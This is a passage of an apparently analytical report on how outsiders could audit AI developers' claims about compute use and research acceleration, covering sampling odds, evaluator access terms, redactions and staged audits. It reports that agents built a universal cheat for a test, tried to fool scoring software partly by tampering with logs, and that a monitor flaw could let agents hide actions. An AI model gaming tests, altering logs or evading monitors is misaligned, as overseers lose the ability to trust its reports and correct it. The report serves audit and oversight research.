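An average success rate can also change when the mix of tasks changes, even if performance on each kind of task stays the same. OpenAI says its agents completed 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks in monitoring training runs but only 25% of those in writing software to run and serve models. Suppose researchers had given agents one monitoring task for every four software tasks, and later gave them three for every two. The average would rise from 36% to 57% without any improvement at either kind of work. The iXBT article notes OpenAI's warning that staff may have changed the mix of tasks they gave to agents.

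Developers can also move work between categories. Suppose a developer uses 40% of its compute for training, 15% for internal inference, 20% for experiments and 25% for customers, and that 25 of the 40 percentage points for training are spent on a model attempting tasks during reinforcement learning. Internal inference is 15% under a narrow definition, but 40% under a broad one that includes those attempts. Either definition can be reasonable, and the categories add up to 100% both ways.

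A developer can hide growth in a category by changing its definition between reports. Suppose the agents' share of compute, reported as internal inference, rises from 15% to 20%, but the developer moves agents that prepare training data, which account for 6 points, to "training". It can then report that internal inference fell to 14%, even though its total compute is correct and matches its cloud bill.

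Aggregated staffing figures can also hide misreporting. According to TechRadar, OpenAI's documented contributions to safety and alignment rose by 77% between January and September. The company attributes the rise to recruitment and to existing employees shifting their attention. If 30 of those 77 points came from monitoring work that the company would have called infrastructure in January, the like-for-like increase would be 47%. Nothing suggests that OpenAI did this, but the published percentage is not enough to rule it out.

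A developer can make such changes visible by publishing its definitions in advance and reporting the previous quarter under both the old and new definitions whenever it revises them. In the example, a reader would see the fall to 14% next to a figure of 20% under the old definition. The reader still could not tell from these figures whether engineers had quietly applied the old definition more loosely.

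To catch loose labelling, someone has to look at individual jobs. The mislabelled work in the 15-cell example makes up 2% of the company's compute. If an auditor draws 150 jobs at random, with each job's chance of selection proportional to its compute, the chance of including at least one mislabelled job is 1 − 0.98<sup>150</sup>, or about 95%. Unlike the cell-by-cell test, this works equally well if the developer has spread the mislabelling evenly across the cells. However, the auditor must be able to recognise a wrong label, and the developer must let someone read 150 entries from its job log.

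## What is lost when a trusted intermediary reads the records for everyone else?

A developer that would never publish its job log might still let a trusted intermediary such as METR read 150 entries from it. Everyone else then has to accept the intermediary's conclusion without seeing the evidence, and the developer has usually chosen the intermediary. The loss of detection power depends on the terms of access, and evaluators accepted very different terms in 2026.

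### Two early visits to OpenAI

Investigators from METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety nonprofits, were due to spend two days at OpenAI investigating the Hugging Face breach. According to Reuters, the investigation grew to six days over three visits. They received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit, after pointing out gaps. Under the original plan, they would have written their report from an incomplete record. They could ask for the missing transcripts only because the gaps were visible, and a developer that removed records more carefully might leave no visible gaps.

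*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that OpenAI agreed the seven questions with the investigators and defined the period in scope, 7 to 13 July. Even within that week, the investigators found that about 1,200 agents were involved and that the agents developed a universal cheat for ExploitGym, the test they were taking, in less than four hours. The agents then spent days trying to trick the scoring software, partly by trying to tamper with logs. Auditors of experiment records therefore have to consider that agents might alter a log even when the developer is honest.

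METR and Redwood each sent one researcher to OpenAI for a separate pilot from 21 July to 11 August, to test the system that monitors OpenAI's internal agents. According to Reuters, the researchers could read internal code and documentation and talk to some technical staff, but OpenAI employees accompanied them and their OpenAI-issued devices never left the building. They found several new vulnerabilities, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from the monitor.

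OpenAI received a 61-page report on the pilot, while the public got a broad summary. OpenAI could redact sensitive information, and METR and Redwood could not independently disclose that it had done so. OpenAI says it has since fixed every vulnerability that affected its production safeguards, but the evaluators haven't verified this. They said the pilot was never meant to give the public full transparency, according to UA.News' *Evaluators find vulnerabilities in OpenAI monitoring system*.

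Those terms are reasonable for a security test, because a published vulnerability helps attackers until someone fixes it. They would be a poor model for checking an acceleration claim. If an evaluator found that a developer's figure was false, the developer could remove the finding from the summary without readers knowing.

### Employee-like access at Anthropic

Anthropic offered much more on 15 October, when it gave six METR staff members company computers, office space and internal tools comparable to those of its own risk-assessment teams. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) quotes the company as saying its employees can share information with the METR team as they would with a colleague who works on alignment risk. The exceptions are customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture.

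Anthropic can't veto what METR publishes, but it can require redactions in narrow categories defined beforehand. METR can say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, as long as it doesn't reveal what Anthropic removed.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) gives compute and training information as examples of what the company considers too commercially sensitive to share publicly. However, compute isn't among the announced exclusions from METR's access, so METR's team may be able to read a compute log in detail but not publish any of it.

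The exclusions could still weaken an audit of that log. To estimate internal inference, an auditor needs to know how much compute an hour of agents' work uses, which depends partly on the model's architecture. Anthropic could supply a measured average instead, but METR would have to trust the measurement. Legal privilege is a smaller problem. If a developer asked its lawyers to investigate suspected mislabelling, it could probably withhold their advice, but the job log would not become privileged just because a lawyer had read it.

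Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* describes three tiers of access for outside evaluators, with METR in the highest. Evaluators in the lowest tier carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit in that tier, is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. Evaluators in the middle tier receive more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions that they may challenge in public.

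### OpenAI's four assessors

OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) explains that six Apollo staff will work inside OpenAI for four months to investigate whether models try to subvert attempts to align or control them. METR will examine OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run so far. According to ITPro, Transluce will look for weaknesses in OpenAI's alignment tests, and Goodfire will analyse models during training, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers.

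None of these projects is designed to check compute allocation, staffing or the pace of research, although an evaluator might come across relevant records.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised in September to match Anthropic's employee-level access. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the assessments but argues that they don't meet that promise. He adds that former OpenAI safety researchers find the conditions unacceptable. OpenAI calls the agreements a first phase, so it may widen them.

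| Arrangement | What evaluators can see | Place and equipment | What the developer can redact | Can evaluators disclose redactions? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR and Redwood on the Hugging Face breach | Transcripts that bear on seven questions about one week. They could not query the main model | OpenAI's offices | Any non-public information | Yes |
| METR and Redwood's OpenAI pilot | Internal code, documentation and some technical staff | OpenAI's devices, kept on site, with staff present | Sensitive information | Not independently |
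| METR at Anthropic | Roughly what Anthropic's risk teams see, apart from the three exclusions | Anthropic's computers and offices | Information in narrow categories defined beforehand | Yes, and they can say whether the redactions were justified |
| Apollo at OpenAI | Selected models, training data, evaluation results, monitoring records and researchers | Inside OpenAI | Confidential information, including evidence, but not a finding just because it is unfavourable | Yes, and they can explain the effect on their conclusions |

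### The October negotiations

Evaluators had to bargain for these terms. Amodei said in September that external evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI endorsed "editorial independence" a few days later. But two people with knowledge of the talks told Reuters that on 5 October both companies were still seeking strict control over publications. They said the companies worried that findings could reveal trade secrets and that embedded staff could take proprietary information to rivals. By 8 October, according to one source, Anthropic's talks with some evaluators had progressed. Anthropic announced METR's terms a week later.

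Both companies dispute parts of this account. Anthropic said the account did not accurately describe all of the company's discussions, and that evaluators it had already worked with control their methods, conclusions and what they publish. Anthropic reserves the right to comment on and approve reports by new evaluators. OpenAI said it was not seeking to approve the full text of reports, and that its standard practice is to redact confidential information and let evaluators disclose whether it made major redactions. Its summer pilot did not follow that practice.

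The accounts are easier to reconcile than they look, because a developer can leave an evaluator's wording unchanged and still control the report by deciding what counts as confidential. Reuters saw a contract that can bar an evaluator from publishing confidential information without the developer's consent.

Evaluators had set out minimum conditions for their work in an open letter in September. More than 200 researchers have signed it, including Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks behind today's AI. The conditions are independent control of findings, broad access to the companies and protection from retaliation. METR's terms at Anthropic largely meet the first two. Retaliation is harder to rule out by contract, since a developer can punish an evaluator by not inviting it back.

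METR proposed in October that developers also allow private interviews with staff. This would conflict with having the developer's employees observe embedded teams as they work, a measure that Reuters' sources said was under discussion. An observer might well stop an evaluator from copying files, but an engineer who knows that her team records agents' work as training is less likely to mention it with a colleague from management in the room.

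### Who chooses the cells?

Suppose a developer with the records in the 15-cell example lets an intermediary read some of the cells in full. The intermediary recognises the mislabelled cell whenever it reads that cell, and never mistakes an honest cell for a false one. If it picks *k* cells at random, the chance of finding the false one is

$$\frac{k}{15}.$$

Reading three cells therefore finds it with a probability of 20%, and reading eight with a probability of 53%. To reach 80%, the intermediary has to read twelve. The chances improve quickly if the developer has mislabelled work in more than one cell:

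| Cells read at random | One false cell | Three false cells |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 20% | 52% |
| 8 | 53% | 92% |
| 12 | 80% | 99.8% |

All of these figures can fall to zero if the developer chooses which cells the intermediary reads, even when it withholds only a few. Suppose it opens twelve cells and withholds three as too sensitive. The intermediary has read 80% of the records and may feel that it has been thorough, but it had no chance of finding the false cell if that cell was one of the three.

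Even an honest developer could withhold exactly the cell that contains the mistake. Its most secret programme is probably its newest, and that may also be where agents have most recently taken over work and where staff have had the least time to agree on labels.

Reading whole cells is also an inefficient way to look for wrong labels. If each cell contains 1,000 jobs, an intermediary that reads three cells reads 3,000 entries for a 20% chance of finding a mislabelled job. The random sample of 150 jobs from the whole company had a 95% chance of including at least one. Reading a whole cell does have the advantage of providing context, since a single entry may not show whether its label is wrong.

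Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs, quoted in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, says, "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab." They can't read everything, and Krell expects them to spend most of their time keeping up. But if checking one job takes an hour, six people could check a sample of 150 jobs in less than a week. For a narrow question like this one, the number of evaluators matters less than whether they can draw the sample themselves from a complete list.

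In its new assessment at OpenAI, METR can set its own priorities and repeat its searches, but only within the one training run that the agreement covers. That run may be a sensible place to look for misaligned behaviour, though it would provide only a small part of the evidence needed to check an acceleration claim about the whole company.

### Follow-up questions

Deep access is valuable largely because readers can change what they investigate as they learn more. When METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February risk report, it read five passages missing from the public version and got answers to more than two dozen questions about specific parts of the report.

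In the 15-cell example, an evaluator might notice a job labeled "training" that never changed a model's weights. The evaluator would naturally then look at everything else the same account launched that month. If the account belongs to an agent and most of its jobs are mislabeled in the same way, the evaluator has found the 30-point gap by following up one suspicious entry. The evaluator can then ask the engineer who set up the account whether it was a mistake, and that conversation could distinguish carelessness from deceit.

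Goyal and colleagues, however, found diminishing returns to deeper access in some of their simulated audits of models, and they suggest that auditors and companies could bargain over several resources at once. For example, a developer that won't show the inside of a model might offer more data instead. With records, a developer might similarly hide the research question and the code in every experiment file but show the launching account, chip-hours and label for every job. This would tell an auditor looking for mislabelled compute more than three complete files would, and it would reveal less to a rival.

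### What the intermediary finds and what it may report

An intermediary that reads eight cells has a detection power of 53%, but this is only the probability that the intermediary finds the misreporting. The public finds out only if the contract also lets the intermediary report it:

$$P(\text{public learns}) = P(\text{intermediary finds it}) \times P(\text{it may report it, given that it found it}).$$

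If the developer redacts half of such findings, the public has about a 27% chance of learning about the false cell. If the developer must approve the whole report, that chance could be zero, even though the intermediary is just as good at finding errors.

A finding that stays private can still be useful. OpenAI could use the 61-page report to repair its monitoring system whether or not anyone else saw it. Similarly, a developer that had mislabelled its compute by mistake could correct the next quarter's figures. Private reports therefore work reasonably well against honest errors but do almost nothing against deliberate misreporting, because the report's only reader already knows about it.

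According to Apollo's summary of its agreement with OpenAI, which Mowshowitz quotes, Apollo can't publish information from discussions with OpenAI's employees unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. (An attestation here is a statement by the company, unlike the hardware signature from an enclave.) If OpenAI declines to attest to something, Apollo can say so and explain how this limits its conclusions.

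Suppose an evaluator may publish what employees say only if the company's records or the company itself confirm it. An engineer tells the evaluator that his team records agents' work as training. The evaluator could publish this if the job log showed it. If the log contained only the false labels, the company would have to confirm that its own report was wrong before the evaluator could publish the engineer's statement.

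Some rule of this kind makes sense because employees can be mistaken, and they may speak more freely if a chance remark won't appear in a report as the company's position. But the rule gives the developer the most control over evidence that employees know but haven't written down, which may include the real reason for a label. Apollo's right to disclose a refusal is therefore important.

### How much does a disclosed redaction tell readers?

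Evaluators can point out that readers learn something from knowing a redaction was made, but how much they learn depends on how often honest developers redact the same kind of thing.

Suppose one developer in ten has a false cell, and an intermediary reads eight of each developer's fifteen cells. A developer always redacts the discovery of a false cell. When the intermediary finds nothing wrong, the developer still redacts that part of the report 30% of the time, to protect a genuine secret. A developer with a false cell then redacts with a probability of 8/15 + (7/15 × 0.3), or about 67%, and an honest one with a probability of 30%. After a disclosed redaction, the probability that the developer has misreported is

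$$\frac{0.1 \times 0.67}{0.1 \times 0.67 + 0.9 \times 0.30} \approx 20\%.$$

So the redaction doubles the reader's suspicion, from 10% to 20%. But if developers redact that part of a clean report 90% of the time, the same redaction raises suspicion only to about 10.5%. If developers can remove any non-public information, redactions become routine and readers learn very little from them. Redactions are more informative when the permitted categories are narrow, as in METR's agreement with Anthropic.

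Evaluators can also describe what is missing from a report. Sato, a METR staff member, listed three redactions from METR's evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5: details of a checklist about the assurances OpenAI had given, some longer extracts from the model's reasoning, and some context about an interim report. He said none of them affected METR's conclusions or tone. A reader who trusts METR can see from this list that OpenAI probably hadn't hidden a damning result.

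METR has also checked redactions against the full text. METR (2025) found that the redactions in Anthropic's first pilot report on sabotage risk were justified on balance and that the public version marked them accurately. In its review of the later report on Claude Opus 4.6, METR (2026) assessed the scope of the redactions and Anthropic's reasons for them. These reviews come close to the independent check that California's redaction rules lack.

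Relying on a trusted intermediary works less well when readers can't see most of the evidence, as in METR's review of Anthropic's pace, because they can't work out whether the estimate should be higher or lower.

### The developer picks the evaluator and can end the access

A developer with something to hide can pick a weak evaluator instead of relying on a restrictive contract. Suppose one evaluator usually reads three cells and another reads eight. Hiring the first instead of the second reduces the chance of discovery from 53% to 20%, and the developer can still truthfully announce an independent audit with no veto.

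Anthropic says evaluators should have expertise and should not own shares in the company they evaluate, but it still decides who meets these conditions and which tier of access they get. The evaluators OpenAI chose vary in how independent they look. Mowshowitz thinks Goodfire's assessment looks a lot like contract work. He says The Information reported that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion. He also says Goodfire turned the offer down, which counts in its favour.

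METR is in a stronger position because it takes no money from AI companies. It reported in August that it had raised commitments of around $71 million in six months, so it could survive losing any one developer's goodwill. But it could not do the same work without access, which donors cannot provide.

Rumman Chowdhury, who runs the evaluation organisation Humane Intelligence, told Reuters that evaluators know their privileged access "comes at a cost". The Hugging Face report offers some direct evidence of this. METR and Redwood said they edited its structure, emphasis, clarity and tone in response to OpenAI's feedback. They also said that, in making judgement calls about drafting and redaction, they considered the risk of deterring developers from inviting outsiders in after serious incidents. They stand by their findings and say nothing else important to their conclusions was removed.

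Readers can't correct for a softened tone, because they don't know how the report would have read without it. The evaluators' reasoning is understandable, since a harsher report might have informed the public slightly better about one breach and left it with no outside investigation of the next. Wanting to be invited back also weakens the argument that repeated access makes evaluators better, because an evaluator who expects to return has more to lose from a harsh report.

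This pressure has limits, since METR criticised Anthropic's risk report three weeks after the company announced the employee-like access. But that doesn't show how a newer evaluator with one client and no reputation would behave.

### Evaluators who work for only one developer

According to Reuters' sources, one measure under discussion would stop evaluators embedded at one developer from working at another at the same time. This would help keep a developer's secrets from its rivals, but it would also rule out the peer comparison that raised detection power from 30% to 68% in the earlier example.

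A ban on individuals is less harmful than a ban on organisations. METR has worked with several developers at once, and its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covers a pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR could keep separate teams at two companies and let one other person see a few agreed figures from each.

METR's confidentiality rules sort non-public information into six levels (METR, 2026). At the most restricted level, only the researchers directly involved know about an unreleased model or which developer made it, and they refer to it by a codename. These rules reduce the damage that one careless or dishonest employee could do, but they also make it less likely that anyone at METR will notice that one developer's figures are inconsistent with another's.

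METR disclosed two security incidents in 2026. Attackers stole a key for using public models and later probed its publicly accessible systems, but METR believes they reached no sensitive information. Embedded staff can limit this risk by working on the developer's own machines, because the records never have to enter the evaluator's systems. But the developer can then see what the evaluator opens, and may be able to tell which figure the evaluator suspects before anyone asks about it.

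### Bank examiners and nuclear inspectors

Anthropic compares its arrangement with bank supervision, in which regulators station examiners inside the largest banks. The daily work may be similar, but bank examiners' authority is very different. In the US, examiners of national banks work for a government agency and have a legal right to examine all of a bank's affairs and question its staff under oath. The bank can't choose them or send them away. With limited exceptions, it can't lend them money, and a senior examiner may not take a job with the bank for a year after leaving the agency.

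The public doesn't see a bank examiner's evidence either, and usually doesn't see the conclusion, because examination reports are confidential. This matters less than it would for an AI evaluator because the examiner's agency can fine the bank or order it to change its practices. An AI evaluator such as METR can only publish its findings, so every restriction on what it publishes reduces the only power it has.

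An intermediary with legal authority may still lack independence. After the financial crisis, the Federal Reserve Bank of New York asked David Beim, a finance professor at Columbia University, to review its supervision of banks. His 2009 report described examiners who had become too deferential to the banks where they worked. Regulators now rotate staff between banks partly for this reason. An AI evaluator could also rotate its staff between developers, but new staff would need months to learn a developer's systems, and more people would end up knowing its secrets.

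Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) are closer to AI evaluators in one respect, because the inspected party has some say over who comes. A state can reject individual inspectors, and in 2023 Iran barred several of the agency's most experienced ones. But the state has accepted inspection by treaty, so it can't replace the IAEA with a friendlier organisation. If its refusals obstruct the agency's work, the agency's board can take the matter to the UN Security Council. The agency must also protect the commercial secrets its inspectors learn, so confidentiality has not prevented inspection.

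Nuclear inspectors also rely much less on the other side's records. They count and weigh material themselves, choose at random which items to measure, and leave seals and cameras behind. If a plant's accounts list 20 kilograms of uranium in a container, an inspector can weigh it. An embedded evaluator who finds a job labelled "training" has no comparable check unless the data centre's power and network readings reach the evaluator without passing through the developer.

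## Can the methods be combined to detect more while disclosing less?

A program in a secure enclave can compare every label with the data centre's power readings, and an embedded evaluator can then ask an engineer about the labels that don't fit, so a person has to read only a fraction of the records. The two methods also fail in different ways, so combining them can catch misreporting that one of them would miss.

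### A staged audit

For the developer in the 15-cell example, each quarter's audit could have four stages:

1. The developer publishes company-wide figures and the definitions behind them. It also gives the auditor a digital fingerprint of its job log, so that it can't quietly rewrite the log later.
2. A program in an enclave compares all fifteen cells with estimates based on independent anchors, and lists the cells that fail.
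3. A trusted intermediary reads every cell that fails, plus three that it draws at random from all fifteen.
4. The intermediary publishes its conclusion, along with a list of what the developer refused to show or redacted.

The intermediary should draw its three cells only after it has the fingerprint. A developer that knew the draw in advance could correct only those cells. The principles that Hurel and colleagues recommend for outside access also suit the third stage, since they include giving evaluators only the data they need and only for a limited time.

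The published figures commit the developer to a number, but a company-wide average can hide a false entry in a single cell. The automated tests check each cell separately, but their reliability depends on the records behind the auditor's estimates, and they can't show whether a false label was careless or deliberate. A human reader can investigate why a cell failed and may notice a false label that passed the tests. The list of refusals makes it harder for a developer to close an awkward cell to inspection without outsiders knowing.

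None of this helps with records that never enter the system. Suppose the developer runs a sixth research programme on computers rented through a partner company and leaves it out of the log. Reading all fifteen cells would not reveal it, and a cloud bill helps only if the auditor knows which cloud provider to ask. The developer's accounts might show payments to the partner. Otherwise, the auditor has to rely on someone who knows about the programme to report it. Brundage and colleagues suggest paying bounties to whistleblowers who report unaccounted-for computing power.

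### What the combination catches in the 15-cell example

The table compares the methods for one quarter, again assuming that a reader always recognises the false cell and never mistakes an honest cell for a false one. Detection power depends on whether the auditor's estimates come from independent records, from records the developer has falsified, or from an equal mixture of the two.

| Method | Cells a person reads at an honest developer | Power, independent records | Power, half falsified | Power, all falsified |
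|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public quarterly average | 0 | 46% | 19% | 5% |
| Enclave tests alone | 0 | Over 99.9% | 63% | 5% |
| Three random cells alone | 3 | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| Staged audit | About 3 | Over 99.9% | 69% | 20% |
| Staged audit with looser tests | 3.6 | Over 99.9% | 93% | 24% |
| Full disclosure | 15 | 100% | 100% | 100% |

In the rows for the public average and the enclave tests alone, power is the chance of a flag at a 5% false-alarm rate. In the other rows, it is the chance that someone reads the false cell.

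If the tests pass because the developer falsified their inputs, the audit relies almost entirely on the random reading, which finds the false cell 20% of the time. A developer that falsifies one cell every quarter runs that risk repeatedly. If the intermediary makes a fresh draw each time, the chance of finding at least one false cell in a year is

$$1 - 0.8^4 \approx 59\%.$$

That takes 12 readings out of 60 cells, a fifth of what full disclosure would require. Reading five cells a quarter instead of three would raise the chance of detection to 80% and take 20 readings a year. An 80% chance of detection within a single quarter would take 12 readings in that quarter. The staged audit is therefore much better at catching repeated false reports than a single false report, such as one timed to precede a stock-market listing.

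These figures are too optimistic if false labels are hard to recognise. A reader who recognises the false cell only half the time has a 10% chance of finding it each quarter and a 34% chance over a year.

The looser tests in the table are possible because a person checks each failure. If a failure counted as an accusation, the program would flag a cell only when the estimate was 2.71 standard deviations above the report. Since a failure only means that somebody reads the cell, the threshold can be 1.645 standard deviations. Each honest cell then has a 5% chance of failing, so the intermediary reads about 0.6 more cells a quarter. The lower threshold raises the power with half-falsified records from 69% to 93%.

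Using the two kinds of check together also makes it harder for a developer to choose where to hide a falsehood. If the developer spreads 30 points of mislabelled inference evenly over fifteen cells, each gap is small enough to pass most automated tests, but every cell the intermediary draws contains false labels. If the developer concentrates the falsehood in one cell, a random draw can easily miss it, but the tests will catch the gap if the auditor has independent records.

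### Can more data make up for less access?

In the simulated audits by Goyal and colleagues, access was decisive for catching a developer that passed off a model's answer to one input as its answer to another. Goyal and colleagues also measured how far other resources can replace access. They trained small neural networks to act as auditors and varied how far the auditor could see into the model, how much data it could collect from the model, and how large the auditing network was, which represented the auditor's computing power. They tested each combination 64 times on three tasks.

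One task, which used 1,650 small classifiers, was to estimate how differently a classifier treated two groups of people. A larger auditing network reduced the average error by 0.02 to 0.10, while deeper access reduced it by only 0.01 to 0.03. This makes sense because the difference in treatment is a difference between two averages of the classifier's outputs, so an auditor who sees enough outputs can estimate it without looking inside the classifier.

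The score for detecting substituted answers was the chance that the auditor would rate a manipulated answer as more suspicious than an honest one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. An auditor that saw only the model's yes-or-no answers stayed at about 0.5, however much data or computing power it had. Seeing the raw score behind each answer added 0.08 on average, and seeing all the model's internal layers added roughly another 0.11. The average auditor with full access still reached only about 0.7.

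The last task was to detect lies by four open language models with 24 to 72 billion parameters. More data could partly make up for less access. An auditor with 3,000 transcripts and no view of the model's internal layers scored 0.90, while one with 100 transcripts and a single internal layer scored 0.92. With 3,000 transcripts and one layer, the score was 0.98. But the auditors did much worse on kinds of lie they hadn't trained on. Even with the most data and deepest access, their average score fell from 0.99 to 0.67.

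The manipulation task most closely resembles falsifying records. The simulated developer chose plausible substitute answers, just as a real developer can report a false compute share and a false count of agent sessions that agree with each other. Collecting more quarterly averages of the same kind would not expose the false figures. An auditor who suspects deliberate misreporting should therefore be reluctant to give up the job log in exchange for additional aggregated data.

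The comparison is limited because a model calculates its answer from its internal layers by a fixed procedure, so a substituted answer will tend to conflict with those layers unless the developer fakes them too. Job labels, however, are written by people, and one manager may control several of the records that should contradict a false label. Deeper access to a company's files could therefore help less than deeper access to a model, which makes independent anchors more important. Goyal and colleagues say their method could also measure the value of documentation and logs, but they haven't tried it.

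There is also no obvious way to train an auditor of business records. The auditing networks learned from thousands of labelled examples of honest and manipulated answers, and no similar public collection of falsified job logs seems to exist. The networks' poor results on unfamiliar lies suggest that a program designed to detect agents' work recorded as training might miss other kinds of falsification, such as recording that work under a different category. This is a good reason to have a person read some of the cells that the program has passed.

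### How much confidence should an audit claim?

Readers of an audit report need to know how thorough the audit was, and Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to indicate this. The levels are meant for claims about safety and security, but most of the distinctions between them also apply to claims about acceleration.

| Level | Typical length | Evidence about compute and experiments | What the audit can reveal | What it can miss |
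|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months | The company's own statements about training | Glaring gaps between policies and documents | Any intentional concealment |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months | Compute allocation records and samples of training logs | Careless practice and cherry-picked results | Long-running concealment, undisclosed training runs |
| AAL-3, high | Several years | Detailed logs and an account of all computing power, with cryptographic proof of origin | Most concealment, including major undisclosed training runs | Very sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitoring system |
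| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident logs, hardware checks and unannounced inspections | Deliberate deception, even small hidden inference jobs | Methods of evasion that nobody has thought of |

AAL-2 is the lowest level that would test an acceleration claim, because an AAL-1 auditor takes most of what the company says at face value. METR's review of Anthropic's pace looks most like AAL-2, since it lasted months and drew on interviews and internal documents, though METR may have seen only totals for compute. An AAL-2 auditor could well find a label that an engineer chose carelessly, but assumes that the company isn't actively deceiving them and that the sampled records are typical of the rest.

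Catching deliberate misreporting would take at least AAL-3. Even that might not be enough to expose the mislabelled cell, which contains only 2% of the company's compute for the quarter. Brundage and colleagues describe AAL-3 as revealing undisclosed *major* training runs, and mention small hidden inference jobs only at AAL-4. In January 2026, they thought AAL-3 might be ready in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027, if significant investment began soon.

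The staged audit would fall between AAL-2 and AAL-3. It tests every cell and doesn't rely on the company's word for the estimates, but it has no complete account of the developer's computing power, so it could miss an unlisted programme. It may be easier to build than a full AAL-3 audit because it checks one claim instead of the whole company. The level needed depends on how people use the claim. AAL-2 is probably enough for a figure in a press release. If crossing a threshold would force a developer to slow its research, the developer would be much more tempted to cheat, so an auditor who assumes honesty would be the wrong choice.

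### Which records could stay with internal auditors?

Many large companies have an internal audit department, whose staff work for the company but report directly to its board. Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025), in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, sort the information these auditors need into four types. The last two columns of the table apply these types to acceleration claims.

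| Type of information | Sensitivity | Use in checking an acceleration claim | Who could read it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structural, such as organisation charts and board minutes | Low | Who produces the figure, and who benefits from it | Outside auditor |
| Procedural, such as written methods and system documentation | Moderate | How staff must label compute, and when the rules changed | Outside auditor |
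| Operational, such as interviews and incident records | Medium to high | Whether staff follow the labelling rules | Outside auditor, in private |
| Technical, such as logs, code and model weights | Highest | Whether a job really was training | Enclave and outside reader for job logs, internal auditors for code and weights |

Someone outside the company needs to review the labelling rules, because a change of definition can alter the published figure without any false entry in the log. Sharing these rules reveals fairly little to a rival. An outsider also needs to conduct the interviews, because an engineer may not want to tell another employee that a manager asked for a convenient label.

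Internal auditors would be most useful for checking the details that developers least want to release. For example, they could measure how much compute an hour of agents' work uses and pass on only the result, without revealing the model's architecture. The outside auditor could then compare that result with power readings from a few known jobs.

Leaving whole cells to internal auditors is riskier. Suppose the developer considers one of its five programmes too secret for outsiders. Internal auditors read that programme's three cells, and the intermediary draws three from the other twelve. If the false cell is equally likely to be anywhere and the internal auditors report honestly, the chance of finding it is

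$$\frac{3}{15} \times 1 + \frac{12}{15} \times \frac{3}{12} = 40\%,$$

which is twice the chance with the intermediary alone. But a developer that controls its internal auditors could put the false cell in the secret programme, and the chance would fall to zero. This arrangement would work well against honest mistakes and badly against fraud.

Brundage and colleagues don't consider internal audit independent enough to provide credible assurance on its own. Gomez and colleagues favour a mixed model, with a permanent head of internal audit who brings in outside specialists. They also warn that researchers who become internal auditors could end up checking systems they recently helped to design, unless the company makes them wait before they start auditing.

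According to Gomez and colleagues, companies rarely audit the same area every quarter, even in high-risk industries, because a full audit takes weeks and keeps staff from their other work. Automated checks can run more often with little disruption. The staged audit might therefore be practical every quarter if people read only a small amount of material each time and the full review of methods and interviews happens only once a year.

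### Refusals and disputed redactions

A developer will sometimes have a good reason not to open a cell, but the permitted reasons can be broad enough to cover almost anything. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that OpenAI chooses which staff Apollo Research may interview and can withhold information from it on grounds of technical infeasibility, security or intellectual property. Intellectual property alone would cover most entries in an experiment log. (The magazine's parent organisation is suing OpenAI over copyright.)

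*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) recommends a stricter default, under which evaluators get any additional information they request unless the developer gives them a specific reason for refusing. It also recommends that the developer have only a narrow right to redact the report, and that the evaluator state whether the redactions matter to the conclusions.

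The two sides may still disagree about a passage. A person with knowledge of past dealings told Reuters (*Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*) that what developers regard as crucial intellectual property can overlap with what evaluators need to judge a model's risk. For example, Anthropic's breakdown of what caused its acceleration would be useful both to a rival and to anyone checking METR's estimate.

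Brundage and colleagues suggest sending disputes about redactions to arbitration, or eventually to a body that sets standards for AI auditors. The arbitrator would have to read the disputed passage under the same duty of confidentiality as the intermediary. A deadline of a few weeks would help prevent a developer from keeping a finding secret until people lost interest in the quarter it covered. In the meantime, the intermediary could publish the rest of its report and mark the passage as disputed.

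Charnock and colleagues would escalate serious concerns first to a senior employee responsible for safety, then to the board or an oversight body such as Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, and to a government if the company fails to act. The board is a sensible place to report a careless error, but it is less reliable when the false figure has raised the company's value, because directors may own shares and so have a reason not to correct it.

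Brundage and colleagues think auditors should draw adverse inferences if a developer refuses access without an adequate reason, and they cite financial auditing standards as a precedent. Those standards are milder, because a financial auditor who can't get enough evidence qualifies the opinion or declines to give one, but doesn't have to conclude that the accounts are false.

How suspicious a refusal is depends on the stage at which it happens. Suppose one developer in ten has a false cell and never lets an outsider read it, and that any developer refuses one request in ten for genuine reasons. If the developer refuses to open the randomly drawn cells, the probability that it has misreported rises from 10% to

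$$\frac{0.1 \times (0.2 + 0.8 \times 0.1)}{0.1 \times (0.2 + 0.8 \times 0.1) + 0.9 \times 0.1} \approx 24\%.$$

If the developer refuses to open a cell that has failed the strict test against independent records, the probability that it is misreporting is about 96%, because only 5% of honest developers have such a cell and a tenth of those would refuse. If half of those honest developers refused, the probability would still be 82%.

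If the developer refuses to show a randomly drawn cell, the intermediary could reasonably ask an internal auditor to read that cell and then draw another. If the developer refuses to explain a failed test, the intermediary should say publicly that it could not confirm the developer's claim. It should also say publicly which kind of refusal occurred, because a count of refusals alone would make the two look equally serious.

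### Who pays the auditor?

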